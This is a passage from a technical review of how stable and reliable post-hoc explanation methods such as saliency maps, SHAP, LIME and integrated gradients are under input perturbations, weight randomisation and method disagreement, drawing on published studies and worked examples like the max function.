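The next step was to choose the new explanation in advance. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for an altered image x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

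‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation map, t is the map the researchers want to produce, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the explanation closer to t, and the second limits changes in the output.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on 100 images for each of six methods, including gradient saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. For each run, they picked two random ImageNet photographs and altered one so that its explanation map would match the other's. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanation maps were close to the targets. The network, VGG-16, gave every altered photograph the same class as before, and the median change in its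 outputs was around 0.001. One picture of a dog received the explanation map of a cat, and another picture received a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Comparable searches worked on three other network designs, on CIFAR-10, and on integrated gradients, the method that had been hardest to disrupt in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. Producing a plausible map of the wrong features is a stronger result than scrambling the map, which might make an auditor suspicious. The search requires access to the network, so in this form the network's owner or someone with a copy could use it, but an ordinary applicant could not.

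### Measurements since 2025

These early experiments showed that small changes in the input can alter an explanation, mostly by searching for such changes and mostly on photographs. Several recent studies measure how much explanations change under ordinary variation in the input, and they include tabular data and text.

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, examined three models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of their traffic: a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, produced the explanations. Tolay took 100 cases, half of them attacks, and added noise to nine continuous measurements, such as the traffic rate. Tolay scaled the noise to 0.5%, 1% or 2% of each measurement's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values, and counted a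 changed case only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence in an attack moved by no more than 0.05.

Tolay measured the overlap between the two lists of top five features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If one of the five features changes, the lists share four of six features, and the index is 0.67.

| Model | Mean top-5 overlap at 0.5%, 1% and 2% noise | Median rank correlation at 0.5%, 1% and 2% noise |
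|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.91, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.993, 0.986, 0.981 |
| Random forest | 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.997, 0.994, 0.990 |
| XGBoost | 0.81, 0.78, 0.75 | 0.975, 0.967, 0.957 |

These explanations were largely stable. At 1% noise, the set of top five features typically did not change for the decision tree and the random forest. For XGBoost, one of the five was typically replaced, though the full ranking hardly changed. An analyst who reads only the top five features would notice that replacement, but the rank correlation would not reveal it.

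The averages also obscure the fact that explanations changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic. Tolay compared the full lists of scores, including their signs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. For the decision tree at 1% noise, the average similarity was 0.999 for harmless traffic but 0.91 for attacks. The other two models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Security analysts most need to understand attacks, so the overall figures are a little too favourable for that use. They also come from a single dataset and very small amounts of noise.

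Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues reported less reassuring results in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024, revised 2025). They trained neural networks on eight tabular datasets and generated 100 variants of each test case. To keep the variants realistic, they moved the numerical features about 5% to 15% of the way towards a typical record from a similar group, and occasionally copied one of that record's categorical values. They discarded any variant that changed the predicted class.

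For each case and each of its variants, Vascotto and colleagues combined the rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP into one ranking. They then averaged the rank correlations between the original case and its variants. They called a case unstable if this average was below 0.80. They called a case above 0.80 stable if similar cases also tended to score above 0.80, and uncertain otherwise. The last column of the table shows how many cases were unstable when they averaged the three methods' scores instead of combining the rankings.

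| Dataset | Test cases | Stable | Uncertain | Unstable | Unstable with averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 500 | 74.6% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 4.8% |
| Cancer | 50 | 62.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Mushrooms | 400 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| White wine | 200 | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Census income | 1,000 | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% | 20.1% |
| Bank marketing | 1,000 | 65.2% | 7.1% | 27.7% | 39.0% |
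| Home-equity credit | 500 | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| Ocean data | 10,000 | 79.1% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 30.5% |

Excluding the mushroom and wine datasets, between 15% and 30% of cases had unstable explanations by the combined ranking. A score below 0.80 means that some features moved a long way in the ranking, since swapping seven separate pairs of neighbours among 15 features still gives a correlation of 0.975. Vascotto and colleagues had left out LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency from the start because earlier work had found them unstable, so these figures cover only methods with a better reputation for stability.

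However, the exact shares of unstable cases depend heavily on the scoring. Averaging the scores removes every unstable case from the cancer data and doubles the number in the ocean data. Vascotto and colleagues attribute the extreme results for mushrooms and wine to using one threshold for all datasets. The mushroom variants may also have differed from the originals by more than a small amount. All 21 mushroom features are categorical, and each had a 15% chance of taking another record's value, so about three features per variant took a value that could differ from the original.

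Models' predictions differed more often in cases with unstable explanations. Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes but similar accuracy on the home-equity data. At least one network predicted a different class in 44% of the cases with unstable explanations, compared with 18% of the rest.

Integrated gradients can look very stable when random noise is added to images. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and explained a ResNet-18's predictions. They scored stability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. Integrated gradients scored 0.9921, or a Δ of about 0.008, and the median change in the attributions was 0.0020.

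This is compatible with the finding that fewer than 30% of the top pixels remained among the top pixels after noise was added. CIFAR-10 images are small, and Ghorbani and colleagues had already found them less sensitive. The measures also differ. If many pixels have nearly equal scores, tiny changes can reorder them without changing the map much overall. A distance of 0.002 is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were. Sengupta and colleagues add that these stable maps mainly highlighted edges rather than more meaningful features.

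Searches and larger images remain a problem for integrated gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that imperceptible changes to the input can drastically alter the method's maps. It tests a modified version on eleven image networks, including several transformers, a newer design than the networks in the early experiments. The modified version was up to four orders of magnitude more stable than the original. This shows that integrated gradients had room for improvement on current networks, but the ratio does not measure how much a typical map changes.

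The evidence for text is weaker. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so researchers replace them with synonyms. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues did this to film reviews, giving each word a 20% chance of replacement. They used SHAP to explain how three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, classified the reviews as positive or negative. Their stability score fell by 9% to 14% for BERT and RoBERTa. On one set of test sentences, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop.

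The score, however, is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of different reviews with the same label. Two reviews can be positive for unrelated reasons and in different words, which may be why the similarity was low even before the synonym replacement. For DistilBERT it was below 0.02 throughout, so it had little room to fall. The drop shows that explanations within a class became less alike after the rewording, but not how much the explanation of any one review changed. To measure that, Sakib and colleagues would have had to compare each review's explanation with that of its own paraphrase.

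## Does an unstable explanation show a fault in the method or in the model?

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs, so a clinic might use it to score a patient by the worse of two test results. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are almost the same, and both give 1.00. At the first input, a tiny change in x₁ changes the output but a tiny change in x₂ doesn't, so the gradient is (1, 0). At the second input, only x₂ matters, so the gradient is (0, 1). If the gradient is used as the explanation, the explanation changes 100 times as much as the input. If the smaller number is 0.999 instead of 0.99, the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two numbers get closer.

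Both gradients are correct, and the function does what the clinic wants. But a doctor who reads "test 1" one day and "test 2" the next may conclude that the patient's condition has changed.

Shapley values can be much steadier than integrated gradients for the same function. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values change only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), because either test result could almost replace the other. Integrated gradients change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the larger input stays larger along the whole path from the baseline. The instability therefore comes from the combination of this function and the explanation method.

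### Why gradients jump

For a function without kinks, the change in the gradient depends on the second derivatives. If S is the score of the predicted class and δ is a small change in the input, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same at every input.

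Ghorbani and colleagues use this approximation to explain why images are so vulnerable. They take the simplest curved model, S = g(w·x), which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a curved function g. Suppose every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum. Each entry of the gradient then changes by the fraction

ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) × g″/g′

The sum in brackets tends to grow with the number of inputs, d. If w has length 1 and all its entries are equal, the sum is √d, which is 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a small CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. This agrees with the finding that explanations were more stable on CIFAR-10.

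The simple model can't account for all instability. In that model, changing the input changes the gradient by the same fraction for every feature, so the ranking of the features stays the same. The direction of input change that most alters the gradient is also the one that most alters the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these two directions differ in a two-layer network, and report that they can be at right angles in deep networks. This is why a search can alter the explanation while holding the prediction steady.

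Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which have a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else. The max function is itself a tiny network of this kind, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is constant on each side of the line x₁ = x₂ and jumps at the line. To deal with such kinks, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

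A large β gives almost the same function as ReLU, and a small β rounds the corner more. They then consider all the inputs that share one output value, which together form a surface. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An altered image with an unchanged output lies on the same surface as the original, so its gradient can differ in direction only if the surface bends between them. Their theorem limits how much:

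‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀) ≤ βC × d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs on the surface, h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and d is the shortest distance between the inputs along the surface. λ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient does not shrink to zero nearby.

For the max function, the surface where the output is 1.00 forms a right angle at (1, 1), and the two inputs lie on different arms of it. A sharp corner has infinite curvature, so the bound sets no limit. In a network with many bends, two images that look identical can also be much farther apart along the surface, which is the distance the bound uses, than in a straight line. The bound limits how much an explanation can change but doesn't predict how much a typical one will. It also covers only gradients,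 although the same searches worked on layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Where the fault lies

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the saliency maps to the fragility of the network, not to the explanation methods. They point out that a map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the change to the input. On this view, the change in the map is accurate information about the network.

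Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They consider a classifier that relies partly on the object in a photograph and partly on background noise, which matters for some images but not for others. A developer looking for bugs needs to know exactly what affected the output, including the noise. Someone who also wants to understand the objects themselves needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

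Sometimes the fault is clearly in the explanation. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) describe two features that are always equal in the data. The black box uses only x₂, but a simple imitation of it uses only x₁. The imitation matches every prediction until the two features differ, and then it fails. Rudin makes the same kind of objection to the surrogate for COMPAS.

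Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy is to fit the imitation E to the black box B under the worst changes in a permitted set. They choose the E that minimises the average, over the data, of

the largest value of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) over all permitted changes δ

The permitted changes alter a few features by limited amounts. In the example, moving x₁ alone would expose the faulty imitation. In tests on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, where the people in one subgroup differed from those in another, the method's explanations held up better across subgroups than those of LIME, SHAP and a third method. They also matched the black box at least as well on the original data. However, the method relies on the black box's answers to altered records, some of which may be unlike any real person's.

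Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual stability tests mix up the two kinds of fault, because they penalise the method when the network itself treats similar-looking images differently. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy images. They propose to call two inputs similar only if they are close together and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score:

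|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

F is the class's score before the network converts it to a probability. They measure instability as the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of such inputs.

To find similar inputs, they trained a separate generator network for each image, which took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. They compared about eight attribution methods on digits, CIFAR-10 images and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they used a well-trained network and one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9% accurate and the other was 56.9% accurate.

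The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which uses nearby training examples as the similar inputs, ranked them differently for each network. On CIFAR-10, the older measure placed integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their measure isolates the weaknesses of the method.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because a measure that mainly reflected the size of each method's scores would also produce a consistent order, and the definition doesn't correct for size. The condition on the outputs is also loose, since δ is set to 5 and a change of 5 in one raw score multiplies the odds of that class by about 148 if the other scores stay the same. The printed formula for training the generator penalises differences smaller than δ, the reverse of what the definition requires.

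Matching the outputs more closely also would not show whether the method or the model is at fault, because the network may still have computed the same output differently for the two images. The max function gives exactly the same output for the two inputs, yet its gradient flips. In the bull mastiff example, the class probability stayed almost the same while the saliency map changed.

### Smoothing and its price

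If sharp bends cause the jumps, one remedy is to round them off when computing the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for predictions but compute its explanations from a copy with softplus units, usually with β around 1. On manipulated images, lowering β to smooth the units further brought back the original explanation. Even when they targeted the smoothed explanation directly, it was much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed one.

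An older method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU unit, softplus smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples of a certain bell-shaped noise. In deeper networks, the two methods' maps only look similar. Softplus smoothing needs one gradient calculation, compared with 10 to 50 for a typical use of SmoothGrad.

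Applied to the max function, softplus smoothing has these effects:

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Output of the smoothed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.003 |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 1.69 |

With β = 1 the explanation hardly changes, but it describes a function that outputs 1.69 instead of 1.00. The smoothed gradient is arguably more useful to the doctor here, since the two results are practically tied. At (3, 1) the smoothed gradient is misleading. It is (0.88, 0.12), although x₂ would have to rise by 2 before it affected the real output.

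LIME can have the same smoothing effect. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a version for continuous features that samples inputs from a normal distribution around x and fits a linear model to the outputs. It has no closeness weights and no limit on the number of features. With enough samples, it gives exactly the same explanation as SmoothGrad with the same noise:

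score of feature i = covariance of aᵢ and f(a), divided by σ²

Here a is a random sample and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Their theorem says that L for both methods is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, so more noise gives more stability. For the max function with σ = 0.1, averaging turns the two gradients into (0.528, 0.472) and (0.472, 0.528), a ratio of 5.6. The theorem gives a limit of 5, so its constant appears to be slightly too small, though the ratio falls as σ grows. The theorem does not cover ordinary LIME.

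As σ increases without limit, the averaged gradient of the max function approaches (0.5, 0.5) for every patient, which is perfectly stable but useless. The comparison by Kiourti and colleagues gives some evidence of this trade-off in real networks. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the scores predicted the change in output. That test suits methods designed to account for removed features better than it suits gradients, so it may exaggerate the trade-off.

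A developer can also make the model smoother, so that the explanation still describes the model people use. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove that a smoother model limits how much SHAP scores can change between nearby inputs. If the model's output changes by at most K times the distance between any two nearby inputs, the SHAP scores change by at most 2√d × K times that distance, where d is the number of features. For the max function, K is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is about 2.8 times the distance, and the Shapley values above changed by 1 times the distance.

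The theorem also covers models that are smooth only for most pairs of inputs. But SHAP runs the model on records with features removed, so the model has to be smooth on those too. Khan and colleagues prove similar results for occlusion and other methods that remove features. These methods need only a limit on how steep the model is, while gradients need a limit on how sharply it bends. The max function is never steep but bends sharply, so it can have stable Shapley values and an unstable gradient.

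Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions also seems to improve its saliency maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, trained versions of an ImageNet network with increasing penalties on steep gradients. The larger the change needed to alter a network's predictions, the more closely its saliency maps resembled the images. On handwritten digits the effect levelled off. They note that every known defence against such attacks reduces accuracy. Their experiment measured this resemblance, which makes a map easier to read but is not the same as stability.

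### Are explainable-by-design models more stable?

The three-rule list that matched COMPAS can also give unstable explanations. For a 20-year-old man with four prior offences, the list predicts arrest under its first rule, which covers men aged 18 to 20. When he turns 21, it makes the same prediction under its third rule, which covers people with more than three prior offences. The explanation changes from his age and sex to his criminal record although only his age has changed, and both explanations are perfectly faithful to the model.

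In his case the instability comes from the order of the rules. All three rules predict arrest, so moving the third to the top would leave every prediction the same and give him the same reason at both ages. No reordering helps a man with two priors, because only the first rule covers him at 20 and only the second covers him at 21. The list's advantage is that readers can see where the reasons change, whereas a single saliency map doesn't show how close the input is to the next abrupt change in the explanation.

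Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to build stability into a more flexible model. It keeps the form of a linear model but lets the coefficients vary:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

Each h is a concept score, each θ is the weight of that concept for this input, and neural networks can compute both. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. The form alone guarantees very little, because weights that can change freely make the model no more readable than any other deep network. Training therefore adds a penalty,

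‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where J contains the derivatives of the concept scores with respect to the input. The penalty is zero when the model responds to a small change as if its weights were fixed.

This stability reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest. On the COMPAS data, a self-explaining network reached 82.0%, against 78.5% for logistic regression. These figures are higher than others for COMPAS partly because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed records whose outcomes differed from those of most otherwise identical records. They found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as the penalty grew, although a moderate penalty often improved accuracy. For one pair of COMPAS records that differed only in race, the network trained with the penalty gave consistent explanations.

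The self-explaining networks were much more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods on every dataset in the comparison. But the stability measure divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, not the input. This is fair for tabular data, where the features serve as the concepts. When the network learns its concepts from images, however, a tiny change in the pixels could transform the concepts, and the network could still score well for stability.

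Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They altered a handwritten 9 so that its concept scores came close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered digit's concept scores were often closer to those of a different digit than the scores of two unaltered images of the same digit were to each other. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, about ten times the limit in the ImageNet experiments. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1.

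They also attacked a network that classifies a digit by its distance from 15 learned examples, called prototypes. Its weights are constant, so by the measure above it is perfectly stable. For one image of a 2, the attack raised the distance to the nearest prototype of a 2 from 0.23 to 1.12, which left a prototype of a 0 closer, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, but its explanation was, in effect, that the image looked like a 0.

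Concept bottleneck models, which use named concepts, are vulnerable too. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small image changes that would erase concepts the model had found without changing the predicted class. They selected 500 test images from each of three datasets and skipped those where the model predicted the wrong class or got too many concepts wrong. For the knee X-rays, whose concepts are graded numerically, they counted a concept as erased if its value shifted by more than a fixed threshold.

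| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answer together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then the answer | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With the strongest defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The percentages are the shares of targeted concepts that the search erased. A standard attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4%, so these changes are unlikely to happen by accident. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training everything together ties the concepts more closely to accidental patterns that help predict the answer. Their defence repeatedly alters the training images to cause as many concept errors as possible and trains the model to get those concepts right anyway. They tested it against attacks quite similar to those used in its training, and a different search might succeed more often.

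An attacker may also want to change the answer. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a model that classifies 15 bird species using 312 concept scores and calculated that a combined change of 0.46 in those scores could change the predicted species. Sridhar reports that a new training method raised the required change to over 4,200. That can't be right, because scores between 0 and 1 can move by a combined distance of at most √312, or about 18, and replacing one bird's scores with those of another species would change the answer of any working model.

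Unstable concepts are a more serious fault than an unstable gradient. Both gradients of the max function were correct, but a concept score also describes the picture. If a bird has black wings and an invisible change to the photograph removes "black wings" from the explanation, the new explanation is false about the bird, even though it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In a medical example from Sinha and colleagues, an altered X-ray still gets the correct overall grade for arthritis but a very high score for bone spurs. A doctor who trusted that score might prescribe expensive drugs, or even surgery, for a problem the patient does not have.

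## How do post-hoc explanations fare when the input is left alone?

A stable explanation can still be useless, so stability tests are not enough. Other tests keep the input fixed and change the model's weights, the explanation method, or the random numbers that the method draws. Researchers have also planted known faults in models to see whether explanations reveal them.

### Randomised weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it learned in training, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on an ImageNet network and several smaller ones, randomising the layers in turn from the output back to the input. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising the examples, and compared its saliency maps with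 those of a normally trained network.

Gradient saliency passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to highlight coarse regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. The detector's outline of a bird can look as convincing as a saliency map.

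*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included black pixels. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network computes. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, so any two maps share hundreds of zeros and their rankings correlate strongly.

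When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the image, because integrated gradients multiply by the pixel's brightness, and multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. The October 2018 paper confirmed the effect of the signs but found that a bird remained visible in the maps after much of the network had become random. The scores therefore depend on the model, but what a viewer sees in the maps may still come mostly from the photograph.

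The failure of guided backpropagation is also open to dispute. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its picture, so an explanation of a random network and a correct explanation of a trained one might both highlight it. They built tasks where only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. These are only example maps, but they show that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

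Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the randomisation test rewards noise. Two maps of random noise are unrelated, so a method that produced them would get an excellent score. But a faithful method may correctly give similar maps before and after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so both maps should give it low scores. In their own tests, which covered parts of an image and measured the effect, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

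The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to a medical-image classifier with a built-in explanation. After randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which suggests a failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test but, citing Binder and colleagues, leaves out a popular measure of visual similarity.

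Recent results are fairly favourable to gradient methods. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input both did well on a weather model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that maps for pretrained vision transformers generally changed a lot when the researchers randomised the weights, but most gradient-based maps changed little when they shuffled the image's pixels. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, which is about right if the comparison uses a suitable task and measure.

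### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but did not expect the numerical scores to match.

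Such disagreement can arise even for a readable formula. Suppose an applicant scored by the lender's three-term formula has 3 missed payments, 2 open loans and 10 years in the job. The gradient is (2, 1, −0.5), which ranks open loans above years in the job by size. The terms are (6, 2, −5), which reverse that order. The rankings differ because the gradient gives the effect of one more loan or year, while the terms give the contribution of all of them.

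Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. On the tabular data, the gradient methods split into the same two groups as in the lender's example. Gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but pairs drawn from different groups disagreed strongly. For the news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, while the pixel-by-pixel correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

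These figures show that a user who treats the methods as interchangeable will get conflicting answers, but they don't show how often a method was wrong. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare users the choice, but both explanations could still be misleading even when they agree.

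LIME can also give different explanations for the same input, because every run draws new random variants of that input. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates this with a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. Across 100 runs on one test case, each with 1,000 variants, LIME did not consistently select the same top five features. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to keep this variation small, so it doesn't explain the disagreement between methods.

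Using more samples reduces the problem, but the random error in an average typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the black box takes most of LIME's time, which tempts users to cut the number of queries and makes the results less consistent. Replacing the random variants with nearby training records gives the same explanation every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this explanation may describe the model badly where there are few records.

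### The impossibility theorem

Some errors remain even when a method runs perfectly. Take a model with one feature x, a baseline of 0 and an applicant with x = 2. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, so the scores add up to the change in output, and the only feature's score must be f(2) − f(0). Here are three possible models:

- A: f(x) = x
- B: f(x) = 3x up to x = 1, and 4 − x after that
- C: f(x) = 2 − x up to x = 1, and x after that

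| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Output if x rises slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | Falls |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Rises |

If a higher output means a better chance of a loan, an applicant should raise x under model A and lower it under model B. The score is 2 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it which to do. Under model C the score is 0, which suggests that x doesn't matter, even though C is identical to A for inputs near the applicant's.

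Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem has two main assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
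2. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, by applying some rule to the scores. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right its specificity when the first behaviour is true and its sensitivity when the second is. Then

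specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule can guarantee a score above 1, which is what a coin flip gets (½ + ½). The proof keeps the function fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value, as with models A and B.

The theorem rules out a guarantee across all such models, but explanations might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image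 test is strict because it treats single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

The result matters because people do use scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. Those values may have been calculated correctly, but they divide up the difference between the output and the baseline, which doesn't establish what would happen if someone changed the rule.

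Several tasks escape the theorem. If the model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs, as a counterfactual method does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. To detect an output change of 1% when one feature moves by up to 5%, n random queries succeed with probability

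1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five queries are enough to reach 92%. For ten features that may change together, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and the count grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore takes far more queries for an open-ended search than for a specific question.

### Missing inputs

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP replace missing features with substitute values. This can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, which violates the validity condition.

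Imagine that two features are always equal in the training data, and that a network has learned

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)²

On every real record the second term is zero, so the output is x₁. At (1, 1) the output is 1. If occlusion sets x₁ to zero, the output becomes 100, so x₁ scores 1 − 100 = −99. If it sets x₂ to zero instead, the output becomes 101, so x₂ scores 1 − 101 = −100. The arithmetic is right, but these large negative scores depend on the model's outputs for records that never occur. Training did not penalize the second term, because the term was zero on every training record.

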